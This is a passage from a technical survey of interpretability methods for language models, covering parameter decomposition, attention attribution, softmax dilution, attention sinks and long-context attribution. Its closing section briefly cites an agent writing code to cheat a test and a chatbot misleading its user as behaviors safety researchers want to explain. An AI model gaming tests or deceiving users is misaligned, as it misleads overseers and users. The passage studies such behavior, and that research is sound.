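| Matrix | First *s* | *m* | Final *s* | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, layer 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Key, layer 1 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.183 |
| Value, layer 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
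| Query, layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Key, layer 2 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Value, layer 2 | 0 | 5.053 | 0 | 0 |

Each query part appears at the position that does the reading, and each key and value part appears at the position being read. Only the first layer's key part departs noticeably from this pattern. The same token *s* gets different importances at its two positions, which is what the attention network was meant to test. Every matrix needs just one part except the second layer's value matrix, which needs about five at a time and eleven in all, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

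Christensen and Smith separately confirmed that the first head finds its target by position. When they left the position information out of the query at *m*, the head's attention to the first *s* fell from 1.0 to 0.094.

The decomposed model reproduced the original predictions almost perfectly, but it didn't reproduce all of the attention patterns. The KL divergence between the original and decomposed patterns was only 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. Training compared only the final prediction, so the first head's pattern could change wherever that didn't affect the prediction. Matching the output is therefore weak evidence that a decomposition matches the attention inside the model, even when every part is at the expected position.

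VPD uses a much larger importance function, an eight-layer transformer that takes the inputs to all the decomposed matrices at all positions. It has no causal mask, so the importance at one position can depend on later text. This makes sense for keys and values, which matter only if some later position attends to them. By its published dimensions, the function has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model it was trained to analyze. The importances therefore come from a network that is itself hard to interpret, although the masks do test its predictions.

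### A small language model in 10,000 parts

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies VPD to a model with 67 million parameters, four layers, six attention heads per layer and a context of 512 tokens. The researchers left out the embedding and unembedding matrices and provided 38,912 subcomponents for the other 24 matrices. Of these subcomponents, 9,972 remained live, meaning their average importance was above one millionth.

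On average, the model uses 205 parts at each position, about 2 percent of the live parts. From first to last, the four layers average 45, 19, 50 and 92. A part's importance at position 3 includes its effects on the prediction there and on all later predictions that attention can carry those effects to. The importance therefore shows where the model uses a part, but not which output that use affects.

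The decomposition is only approximately right. The original model's average prediction loss is 2.71. The loss rises to 2.84 with random masks and to 2.99 with every mask equal to its importance, a level the original model had already reached after about 9 percent of its training. Adversarial optimization does far more damage the longer it runs. The KL divergence from the original predictions is 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. For comparison, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts can still wreck the output, though finding them takes a long search.

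### Query and key parts at different distances

Splitting the query and key matrices also splits every attention score. Leaving out the small remainders, the score that head $h$ at position $t$ gives to position $s$ is

$$a^h_{t,s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c^\top x_t)\; \big(u_c^{h\top} R^{\,s-t}\, u_{c'}^{h}\big)\; (v_{c'}^\top x_s)$$

where $c$ runs over the query subcomponents, $c'$ runs over the key subcomponents, and $u^h$ is the part of a write direction that belongs to head $h$. The outer factors are activations and depend on the text. The middle factor depends only on the weights, the head and the distance between the two positions, through the rotation $R^{\,s-t}$ of the rotary embeddings. Rescaled so that different pairs and heads are comparable, it is called the static interaction strength.

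The pairs resemble the QK attributions of Kamath and colleagues, but they consist of pieces of the model's weights instead of features from a trained dictionary, and there are fewer of them. Layer 1, the second of the four attention layers, has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, which make 720 pairs.

Some pairs interact with nearly the same strength at all distances, so only the content of the two positions matters, while the interaction strength of other pairs changes sharply with distance. The clearest case is a query subcomponent that is important at 97 percent of positions and a key subcomponent that is important at almost 100 percent. Their interaction is strongly positive at short distances and weak or negative at longer ones, so the pair directs attention to recent tokens, whatever they are.

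This is previous-token behavior, which most studies assign to a single head. The layer does have a typical previous-token head, which puts about 60 percent of its attention on the token before. But the same pair of subcomponents has a similar effect in several other heads. Ablating the query subcomponent steeply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had given them much attention. Ablating any other query subcomponent made no visible difference.

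The heads aren't simply duplicates, since their value and output matrices mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, although the evidence for this is weaker. This may be because a single head can't carry all the useful information about the previous token. An attribution method that scores whole heads would divide this shared mechanism among several heads and combine each share with whatever else that head does.

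The same query subcomponent also takes part in a different behavior. Another key subcomponent, important at 16 percent of positions, responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and some common linking words. It interacts with the query subcomponent most strongly at longer distances, so the model can find the last boundary in a sentence or a piece of code. Some heads attend to boundaries a few tokens back, and one attends to boundaries much further away. Which of the two behaviors the query subcomponent contributes to depends on the tokens at earlier positions. We can't tell which from its importance, since it is important almost everywhere.

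### Verbs after "it" and "there"

A rarer query subcomponent in the same layer shows the dependence on earlier positions more clearly. Its activation is high on many forms of "to be" and on other copula verbs (verbs that link a subject to a description), such as "seems" and "remains". But it is usually important only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, as in "there is a theorem" or "it was announced". In "he was excited", its activation is high but its importance is typically zero.

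A query can affect the output only by changing where a head attends, which requires a matching key. Two key subcomponents interact strongly with this query. One responds to "it", and the other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". If neither is active at an earlier position, the query has little to match, so removing it doesn't change the output. The query's activation at the verb can be the same whether or not one of these keys is active earlier, so a score based only on what happens at the verb would not distinguish the two cases.

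The mechanism detects grammar fairly crudely. A verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, and the subcomponent may then count as important, because importance measures what this model uses, even when that use is a mistake.

### Closing a bracket

Attention parts in different layers can also work in sequence. To predict the closing ">" after "< u , v", the model has to move information about the opening bracket three positions forward to "v".

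In layer 1, the query at "v" is the general one that is important almost everywhere. It matches two keys at the opening bracket, the one for recent tokens and the one for boundaries. In layer 2, the query at "v" is more specialized and matches keys that respond to opening brackets and quotation marks. According to the gradient attributions, this query results partly from what layer 1 brought to "v", so the two layers seem to work at least partly in series.

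The researchers tested this by removing, from the original model and only at "v", the subcomponents through which each attention layer writes its output:

| Removed at "v" | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| Layer 1 attention output | 0.015 |
| Layer 2 attention output | 0.02 |
| Layer 3 attention output, except one subcomponent | 0.498 |

They kept one subcomponent in layer 3 because it acts as a constant that sets the general size of activations, and removing it disrupts the whole model.

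Layers 1 and 2 are about equally necessary for the bracket, but judging by the other probabilities, they seem to contribute different things. Without the layer 2 parts, the probability of ")" rises from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of "]" from 0.015 to 0.075. The model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer favors the right kind. Without the layer 1 parts, the most likely next token is the end-of-text token, with a probability of only 0.056.

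Part of the mechanism is already in place two tokens earlier, after "u", where the closing bracket is also the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.119. The bracket is not the most likely token after the comma, presumably because a comma shows that more has to follow. The longer prompt probably makes it clearer that the text is mathematical.

### Six subcomponents or 150

The importances from training cover all predictions at once, so explaining one prediction takes another round of optimization. The researchers hold the subcomponents fixed and look for the smallest set that still gives one chosen token a high probability. On "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. How many subcomponents are behind this prediction depends heavily on the masks used in the search:

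| Masks in the final test | Found without random or adversarial masks | Found with both |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subcomponents | 6 | 150 |
| Equal to the importances | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Adversarial | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female from the token "princess" to the token "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and raise the probability of a pronoun. The same six also predict "her" in "The lady lost her crown". A similar search on "The prince lost" gives six subcomponents that predict "his". They predict "his" even on the princess prompt, which suggests that the model treats the male pronoun as the default.

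But the small circuit gives "her" a higher probability than the full model does, because it leaves out the parts that favor other words. When an adversary can switch those parts partly on, the probability of "her" falls to almost zero. Random masks don't reveal this problem. A search that used only random masks found 14 subcomponents, and the probability they gave "her" also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

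The bracket example is evidence that the adversarial test is useful, even though some of the damage it finds may come from the harmless interference described above. That can happen because, on a single prompt, the adversary doesn't have to find masks that work on many texts. In the circuit for ">", the researchers removed the parts through which layer 1 writes its attention output. With masks equal to the importances, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1, as if layer 1 didn't matter, but with adversarial masks it dropped to 0.021, close to the 0.015 that the same removal gives in the original model.

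Most methods for finding circuits ablate everything outside the circuit in one fixed way, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that many of their results would probably also fail an adversarial test. Even the circuit with 150 subcomponents loses some of its probability under adversarial masks, so it is not a complete account. The researchers could explain only its main routes.

### Parts that work at different positions

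A mechanism usually involves several matrices, so the subcomponents still have to be grouped. VPD does this after training with a clustering procedure that looks for the shortest description of which groups are in use. For two subcomponents that are important equally often, merging them shortens the description if

$$\alpha < \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

where $p$ is the probability that one is important at a position given that the other is, $k$ is the number of groups, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the cost of large groups.

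The procedure counts two subcomponents as occurring together only if they are important at the same position, and the researchers warn that it can therefore miss an induction circuit. In the toy model of Christensen and Smith, for example, the second layer's query is important only at the final *s* and its key only at *m*. Together they form the match that induction depends on, but $p$ is 0, so the rule would not merge them for any value of $\alpha$. The first layer's query and the second layer's key belong to different steps, but both are important at *m*, so $p$ is almost 1 and the rule would put them in one group.

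Counting joint use across positions would help, but a fixed offset would not be enough because the distance between the two *s* tokens varies between sequences. The researchers rarely used clustering because they found most subcomponents interpretable on their own.

### Editing the weights at every position

The masks in these experiments can switch a subcomponent off at one position and leave it on at the next, but a change to the saved weights applies at every position. If a subcomponent has an importance of 0 at every position of a text, deleting it is one of the permitted masks, so the training already covers this edit for that text. If the subcomponent is important at even one position, deleting it will also change the model's computation there.

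Christensen and Smith tried deletions of this kind in GPT-2 small, which they decomposed using only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". In the first MLP layer, they found one subcomponent that was important only at "obe", the second token of "Kobe", and another that was important only at "Bryant". They had to suppress both subcomponents to lower the probability of "basketball" as far as possible, because each part of the name carries the association. The edit had little effect on the sentence about golf. A decomposition based on two sentences can't show what else those weights do, but a further test on 100 made-up facts suggested that the effect was not limited to one example.

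Replacing a subcomponent is riskier than deleting it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes an attempt to make the small model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". The edit has to depend on context, since colons and equals signs mostly occur outside emoticons. The researchers found six subcomponents in an MLP layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all to anything else. They chose one and replaced its write direction with $-\alpha\,\hat u_o$, where $\hat u_o$ is the unembedding direction for the letter "o", scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is needed because this subcomponent's activation is negative on emoticons.

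After the edit, the subcomponent adds

$$-\alpha\,(v_c^\top x_t)\,\hat u_o$$

at every position. With $\alpha = 3$, an activation of −2 adds 6 units in the direction of "o", while a stray activation of −0.1 on an ordinary colon adds 0.3. The causal importance doesn't enter this formula at all. An importance of 0 guarantees only that the model can do without the old contribution, or with a fraction of it. It gives no assurance about a new and stronger contribution along another direction. What limits the side effects is a low activation at other positions, and that was one of the reasons for choosing this subcomponent.

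The edit worked, but ordinary training worked better when there was enough data. The researchers compared the edit with low-rank adapters, small trained additions to the same matrix. Adapters trained on 947 examples disturbed the model less than the manual edit, both within 20 tokens of an emoticon and in other text. Adapters trained on 10 examples disturbed the nearby tokens less than the edit did, but other text more. The researchers say they cherry-picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted only to them.

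### Parts tied to activation features

VPD judges every part by its effect on the model's final output, which becomes a weak training signal for a matrix many layers below. *Weights Read and Write Features*, from September 2026, proposes a more local method called Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD). Its parts only have to reproduce the output of their own matrix:

$$W x_t \approx \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c^\top x_t)\,u_c$$

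Here $g_{t,c}$ is either 0 or 1, and on average 32 parts per matrix are active at each position. The values of $g_{t,c}$ come from a sparse set of features that must also reconstruct the residual stream, so each part corresponds to one feature.

This changes the meaning of importance, because ASPD records which parts of a matrix are active at each position, while VPD tries to record which parts are necessary for the prediction. ASPD's switches at position $t$ depend only on the residual stream at $t$, which can contain information that attention has brought from earlier positions but nothing from later ones. So ASPD can't switch off a value at "bank" on the grounds that no later position reads it. The copula query would probably also be switched on after "he", since it contributes to the query there even if no key matches it.

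In return, the method works on larger models. The researchers tested both methods on one matrix from each of three models. A language model saw four texts on which a part was active and one text from another part, and had to pick out the intruder. Guessing gives a score of 0.20:

| Model | VPD | ASPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.22 | 0.57 |

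Ignoring importances below 0.1, as the VPD researchers recommend, raised VPD's score in GPT-2 to 0.53 but left it at 0.22 in Gemma and 0.26 in Qwen. These tests may understate what VPD can do, because they used the same sparsity penalty for all three models. The VPD researchers describe the penalty as one of the most sensitive settings and advise tuning it for each model. But a version that adjusted the penalty automatically did no better, so tuning it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

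ASPD also leaves out the random and adversarial masks. When its researchers added random masks to a related method, that method's score in GPT-2 fell from 0.54 to 0.18. They still think such masks could make parts easier to edit independently. Without them, training does not ensure that the parts switched off at a position can be partly switched on again without harm, a test the six-part pronoun circuit failed.

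Deleting ASPD parts has a more targeted effect than deleting random ones, but most of the change still falls on other features. In Qwen, the researchers chose one activation feature at a time and deleted the parts with the strongest estimated effect on it. On average, 5.3 percent of the total change in feature activations fell on the chosen feature, 6.7 times as much as with random parts.

The method scores the connection between two parts by multiplying the overlap between the first part's write direction and the second's read direction by the first part's average contribution at positions where the second is active. Contributions keep their signs in this average, so positive and negative ones at different positions can again cancel. For individual prompts, the researchers compute the contribution at each position separately.

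They did this for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, after splitting all 72 attention and MLP matrices into 442,368 parts. In head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, they found a query part that responds to prepositions and a key part that responds to names and pronouns, more strongly when these are repeated. They deleted both parts from the weights and recomputed the head's attention pattern on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Attention from the final "to" to the second "John" fell substantially. This links the attention between those two positions to two small parts of the head's weights, whereas path patching had traced it only to the whole head.

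The explanation is less specific for induction head 5.5. The researchers found a query part for names and a key part for tokens that follow a name, and deleting the pair removed the induction pattern. But "and" after "Mary" and "went" after "John" both follow names, so these two parts can't explain why the head picks out "went". The researchers found no part for "the token after John" and suggest that a finer decomposition might contain one.

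The reported effect of the deletion on head 8.6 is the change in its attention on this one prompt, with its inputs held fixed. But the query and key matrices contain the weights for all twelve heads in the layer, and a part can write to any of them. In the edited model, the deletion would apply to those heads too, at every position of every text.

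## What changes as the context grows longer

The prompt used to test the deletion in head 8.6 has 14 tokens, or 15 with a start-of-text token, while some current models accept a million. In a longer context, an attribution method has more to score, and attention is spread over more tokens. Some facts usually appear more than once, and attention heads operate over distances that don't occur in short prompts.

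### How many scores there are

A head has one attention weight for every position $t$ and every position $s$ it may read from. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a text of $T$ tokens gives

$$144 \cdot \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

attention weights. That is 17,280 at 15 tokens and about 72 million at 1,000. GPT-2 can't read more than 1,024 tokens, but a model with as many heads would have about 720 billion attention weights at 100,000.

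The number of trained weights stays the same as the text gets longer, but scoring them at every position requires more scores. Parameter decomposition of a small language model produced about 10,000 live subcomponents. Scoring the importance of each one at every position requires about 90,000 scores for the cat prompt and 5 million for the model's full context of 512 tokens. A context of 100,000 tokens would need a billion.

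Even storing the attention patterns becomes a problem. In *Stream*, Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) calculate that one head's pattern at 100,000 tokens takes 20 gigabytes. Gemma 3 4B has 272 heads, so storing all its patterns would take about 5.4 terabytes. (The paper gives a total of 3.84 terabytes, which doesn't match its other figures.) They also say that many recent interpretability studies leave prompts of more than 100 tokens to future work. Rahimi and colleagues, for example, used windows of at most 50 words because their method needs a forward and a backward pass for every window at every layer.

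Attribution graphs grow quickly too. Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred active features at each position and up to millions of edges even on short prompts. They prune each graph to the nodes that account for a chosen share of the influence on the output. For one acronym prompt, they compared four settings:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
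| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the fraction of the important nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph, so the default leaves 30 percent of that input unexplained. If a longer prompt spreads the influence over more positions, the graph will need more nodes to keep the same completeness.

### Dilution in the softmax

Suppose one key matches a query and scores 5, while all the others score 0. Its attention weight depends on how many others there are:

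| Keys | Weight of the match | Actual drop if its score falls to 0 | Drop predicted by the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0074 |

The gradient underestimates the effect of this key by a factor of three in the shortest context and overestimates it by a factor of four or five in the longer ones. So an error rate measured on short prompts is a poor guide to the error rate on long ones.

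Fixed thresholds also fail. A tool that ignores attention weights below 0.01 would keep the match among 1,000 keys but drop it among 100,000, even though the match still gets 148 times as much attention as any other key. Comparing each weight with $1/n$, the uniform share among $n$ keys, would identify the match at every length. But a weight can stand out and still have little effect. A match that would add 5 to a logit if it got all the attention adds 4.7 among 10 keys, 0.65 among 1,000 and only 0.007 among 100,000. In the longest context, the other keys hold 99.85 percent of the attention, so a threshold that removes each of them for its small weight removes nearly everything that determines the head's output.

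Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, state the general result in terms of entropy, which measures how evenly attention is spread. If the scores stay within fixed bounds, then

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{H(\text{softmax}(a_1, \dots, a_n))}{\log n} = 1$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $\log n$ its highest possible value. By this measure, attention approaches a uniform spread however well one key matches.

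A trained model can avoid dilution at the lengths it handles by producing larger scores. To keep a weight of 0.94, the match needs a score of 9.7 among 1,000 keys and 14.3 among 100,000. But a head that gives the match a score of 14.3 in a long text may also do so in a short one. Among 10 keys, the match would then have a weight of 0.99999, and gradient methods could miss it because of the saturation described earlier.

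Longer texts also contain more accidental near-matches. If irrelevant scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest is typically about 1.5 among 10 keys, 3.2 among 1,000 and 4.4 among 100,000. A real match with a score of 5 hardly stands out among 100,000 keys.

Another way to avoid dilution is to replace the softmax. Vasylenko and colleagues use a family of functions called α-entmax, which can give irrelevant keys a weight of exactly zero. In one version, sparsemax, the weight is

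$$A_{t,s} = \max(0,\; a_{t,s} - \tau)$$

with $\tau$ chosen so that the weights add up to 1. In the example, $\tau$ is 4, so the match gets a weight of 1 no matter how many other keys score 0. A small model with an adaptive version of α-entmax learned to recall associated items from sequences of 64 tokens and still reached 95.3 percent accuracy at about 65,000. That task is artificial. In a separate language-modeling experiment with 120 million parameters, different heads learned to rescale their scores with length in quite different ways. A single correction for length would therefore probably not suit all the heads in a model.

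*LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) also reports evidence of concentrated attention in a long-context model, one that attends to a small, selected part of its context. It examined one layer on a task with a single relevant fact hidden in a long text. Attention from the question was concentrated on the task description, the question itself and, above all, the hidden fact. The largest weight was about 0.26. The plot's color scale was capped at 0.001 to make weaker long-range links visible, so a threshold of 0.01 would have hidden them.

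### Attention sinks

These examples give every irrelevant key the same score. But in many models, one key, usually the first, scores much higher than the rest regardless of the text. This key is called an attention sink, and the induction head described earlier relies on one when it finds no match.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2 small to particular weights. Every query in GPT-2 includes a trained bias vector $b_Q$, so every attention score includes the term

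$$\frac{b_Q^\top W_K\, x_s}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This term depends on the key but not the query, so it adds the same amount to a given key's attention score for every query. The amount is unusually large at position 1 because the first MLP layer maps that position's learned vector to one with very large values on a few coordinates, and $W_K^\top b_Q$ is large on the same coordinates.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested this account on 300 samples of ordinary text, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. They measured the average attention from positions in the second half to position 1 in layers 4 to 11. If attention were uniform, this average would be 0.034.

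| Change to the model | Attention to position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLP layers | 0.283 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
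| Zero the key weights for the three largest coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

The sink depends on position and hardly at all on which token is there. Few behaviors have been traced this closely to weights, but the explanation is incomplete. Without the query biases, position 1 still gets seven times the uniform share of attention. Architectures that lack query biases or learned position vectors also have sinks, which must form in some other way, so a correction designed for GPT-2 may not work on other architectures.

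A sink can distort attribution. Suppose that the first of 1,000 keys scores 8, a real match scores 5 and the rest score 0. The first token gets 72 percent of the attention and the match gets 3.6 percent, so attribution based on attention alone gives the first token 20 times as much credit as the match. But if the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's useful output comes almost entirely from the match.

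Blocking attention to the first token can have a large effect, even though that token supplies no information about the answer. If the head could not attend to it, the match would get 13 percent of the attention, and the head would contribute 3.6 times as much to the answer.

### When the context repeats a fact

A long report may name the same company on every page. Suppose that several of 1,000 keys hold the same fact and each scores 5, while the others score 0. The table shows their combined attention weight and how much it falls if one copy's score drops to 0:

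| Copies | Combined weight | Drop when one copy is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.002 |

With 50 copies of the fact, the head relies on it more than it does with fewer copies, but each copy looks unimportant when tested alone. Edin and colleagues found this attention self-repair on shorter inputs, where fewer positions were available to take over.

The model also makes its own copies of a fact when attention layers move it to later positions, so removing the activation where the fact first appeared may leave those copies intact. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites evidence that the activation at a period holds a summary of the preceding sentence. An experimenter who wants to test the fact itself has to find all its copies, including paraphrased ones, and remove them together.

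The weights may hold another copy of information in the context. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) studies contexts that repeat what a model learned in training. If a passage says that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, deleting it will probably leave the answer unchanged. Deletion alone can't show whether the model ignored the passage or used it when it was present and relied on training once it was gone.

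### Distances that short prompts never test

With rotary embeddings in their default setting, the slowest pair of numbers in a query turns by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Suppose a query and a key line up perfectly in this pair. Their contribution to the attention score is then proportional to a cosine that changes with distance:

| Distance in tokens | 15 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 31,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
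| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.54 | −1.00 |

On a 15-token prompt, the contribution seems not to depend on distance. At 31,400 tokens, it weakens the match as much as it strengthened it before. Some models use slower rotations, so this reversal occurs at a greater distance. Rosser and colleagues note that many long-context models first train on shorter texts and then have their rotary embeddings adjusted for longer ones. The adjustment changes the angle for a given distance, so a circuit found beforehand needs to be retested afterwards.

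Other designs could remove attention between distant tokens entirely. ALiBi, an alternative to rotary embeddings, lowers each attention score in proportion to distance. Vasylenko and colleagues point out that combining ALiBi with α-entmax creates a cutoff distance beyond which a key gets exactly zero attention.

There is little direct evidence on how mechanisms change with length. When Rahimi and colleagues lengthened their windows from 10 words to 50, the influence of the middle positions fell further below that of the ends. Rosser and colleagues looked for heads that focus on a few earlier passages in a model's written reasoning, and their method picked out different heads at different lengths. They say this needs more research because the change could come from the model or the method.

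### Training attention to be sparse

Many sparse attention methods are designed to save computation. *The Sparse Frontier* (2025) tested some training-free methods on texts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, keeping as little as one-twentieth of the attention. But one-twentieth of 720 billion attention weights is still 36 billion, far too many for the attention to be readable.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained existing models to use as few links as possible. They add a gate to every pair of positions in every head. The gate $G_{t,s}$ is 1 when open and 0 when closed, and the probability that it is open rises with the match between query and key. The head's output becomes

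$$h_t = W_O \sum_{s \le t} G_{t,s}\, A_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Training minimizes the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss near a target slightly above the original loss. If the loss rises above the target, training automatically pushes less strongly to close gates.

GPT-2 small kept 0.22 percent of its attention links, and OLMo-7B, a larger open model, kept 0.44 percent. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, whose original loss was 2.25. On a task that requires copying a letter sequence, nine heads explained 90 percent of the behavior in the sparse GPT-2, compared with 61 in the original. Across all the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges.

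Sparse attention also made attribution graphs easier to explain. For ten graphs in GPT-2, Draye and colleagues examined which query-key pairs carried the effect of one feature on another. In the sparse model, 16.1 times fewer pairs accounted for 90 percent of the attribution. Closed gates have exactly zero attribution, so the method can skip them, which cut computation from hours to minutes per graph.

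The drawback is that the explanation applies to the retrained model. Retraining can reorganize the attention patterns, so a circuit in the sparse model may not be the one the original used, even if both give the same answers. The training sequences were also short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo.

The formula also does not remove dilution, because the gates act after the softmax and keys behind closed gates still receive attention weight. A match with a score of 5 among 100,000 keys would have a weight of 0.0015 even if every other gate were closed. However, the gated weights need not add up to 1, so a head with nothing to read can close all its gates and needs a sink less.

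### Searching for the strongest links

Stream, a method from Rosser and colleagues, keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for a small set of attention links that is enough to preserve the model's output. It divides the text into blocks, usually of 32 tokens, and finds the $k$ most relevant earlier blocks for each block of queries.

Suppose a text has 32 blocks and $k$ is 4. For the last block, Stream starts with four stretches of eight blocks, splits each in half, scores the eight halves and keeps the best four. Two more rounds reduce these to four single blocks. Computation time grows roughly in proportion to $T \log T$ instead of $T^2$, and memory in proportion to $T$. The published algorithm scores each half by its first available block, so it can discard a half without examining a relevant block later in it.

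Stream then looks for the smallest $k$ with which the model still produces the same next two tokens. Rosser and colleagues tested it on two small models:

| Model | Text | Length in tokens | Links removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-1.5B | Reasoning about math problems | 3,000 to 10,000 | 97–99% |
| Gemma 3 1B | A fact hidden in a long text | 1,000 to 20,000 | 90–96% |

On the reasoning texts, the result took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than full attention patterns. This makes it small enough to store, but it may still be too large to read. At 10,000 tokens, a head has about 50 million possible links, so removing 99 percent of them still leaves half a million.

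Rosser and colleagues traced the hidden fact through Gemma by comparing two values of $k$ on a 1,000-token text. The model retrieved the fact with $k = 6$ but not with $k = 3$. They subtracted the smaller set of links from the larger one, which left two apparent routes to the output, one through two blocks in the middle of the text and the other through the last few blocks.

Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims about these routes. Stream covers only attention, not the MLP layers or residual connections, and matching two tokens is a weak test of whether a long answer would stay the same. With a fixed $k$, the method also removes a larger share of the links near the end of the text, because more blocks precede each query there. In tests with stronger pruning, the model failed to retrieve facts near the end of texts longer than 8,000 tokens, and Rosser and colleagues attribute this failure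 to the method.

Sinks also affect the results. In the reasoning texts, the blocks that set up the problem and those that gave the final answer received the most attention. Rosser and colleagues think this is probably because the setup blocks are at the start, where the sink is, and the answer blocks are close to the tokens attending to them.

### Scoring passages instead of tokens

Larger units reduce the number of scores. The schemas described earlier do this for prompts with a common structure, but a long document can simply be split into sentences, paragraphs or conversation turns.

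*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* defines context attribution as scoring each unit of the context by its contribution to the response. The most direct method is to remove passages and measure the effect on the answer. According to *Enhancing Long Document Long Form Summarisation with Self-Planning* (2025), ContextCite ablates parts of the context and measures how the probability of the original response changes. Removing 12 paragraphs one at a time takes 12 extra runs, while removing 100,000 tokens one at a time takes 100,000. Because each test changes only the input, the scores don't identify the heads or weights that used a passage.

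Der and colleagues keep the model's internal features but define them for whole turns of a conversation. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn and train a sparse autoencoder on these averages, with 128 active features per turn. With features from four layers of Qwen-2.5-7B, a ten-turn conversation of 250 tokens gives about 5,000 nodes, compared with 128,000 when each token has its own features. Longer turns don't increase the turn-level count.

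The edge from feature $i$ in one turn to feature $j$ in a later one is an average of gradient estimates:

$$w_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{|T_i|} \sum_{t \in T_i} f_{t,i}\; \hat v_i^\top g_t$$

Here $T_i$ is the set of positions in the first turn, $f_{t,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$, $\hat v_i$ is its direction, and $g_t$ is the gradient at position $t$ of the average input to feature $j$. Effects at different positions in a turn can cancel, as in position-blind circuits. Averaging also dilutes information carried by only a few tokens. If 10 tokens in a 1,000-token turn carry the information, they contribute 1 percent of the average.

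Der and colleagues tested paragraph-level attribution with 12 paragraphs of instructions and eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. They compared each paragraph's share of the attribution with its share on a neutral request. The targeted paragraph's share rose for all eight questions, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For "What is 347 multiplied by 28?", the mathematics paragraph's share rose from 6.2 to 7.0 percent. This was still below the 8.3 percent that an equal division would give, so at least one other paragraph had a larger share. The method detected the relevant instruction only by comparison with the neutral request.

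Averaged features describe a turn's general character well but lose its details. When a language model compared lists of features with a summary of the turn, it chose the averaged features in 87.9 percent of comparisons. When it had to pick the right text from ten candidates, it succeeded 73.9 percent of the time with averaged features and 95.0 percent of the time with the most active token-level features.

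To check the edges, Der and colleagues strengthened features throughout a turn in 300 conversations and measured how later features changed. Almost every edge predicted the right direction of change. The predicted sizes matched the measured ones less well as conversations grew from two turns to six, including for token-level features. Der and colleagues suggest that longer texts accumulate more of the indirect and nonlinear effects that a gradient estimate leaves out.

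## Safety-relevant behaviors that resist per-token attribution

Most of the experiments described so far explain a single output token, such as "Mary" or ">". Safety researchers often want to explain something longer, such as an agent that writes code to cheat a test or a chatbot that misleads its user over several messages. The case for explaining a behavior token by token rests on three premises:

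- Output: the behavior shows in one output token, so a number such as a logit difference can stand for it.
- Causes: each input token makes a contribution that an experimenter can separate from the others.
- Route: the influence travels by a path the method can follow, such as attention within one forward pass.

If a premise fails, the method still returns scores, but they measure something narrower than the behavior.

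A refusal can satisfy all three. Suppose a model answers a harmful request with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and the rest of the reply follows from that word. The difference between the two words' logits at the end of the prompt then measures the decision. The model hasn't written anything yet, so every influence on the decision runs through one forward pass, and patching can test the tokens of the request one at a time.

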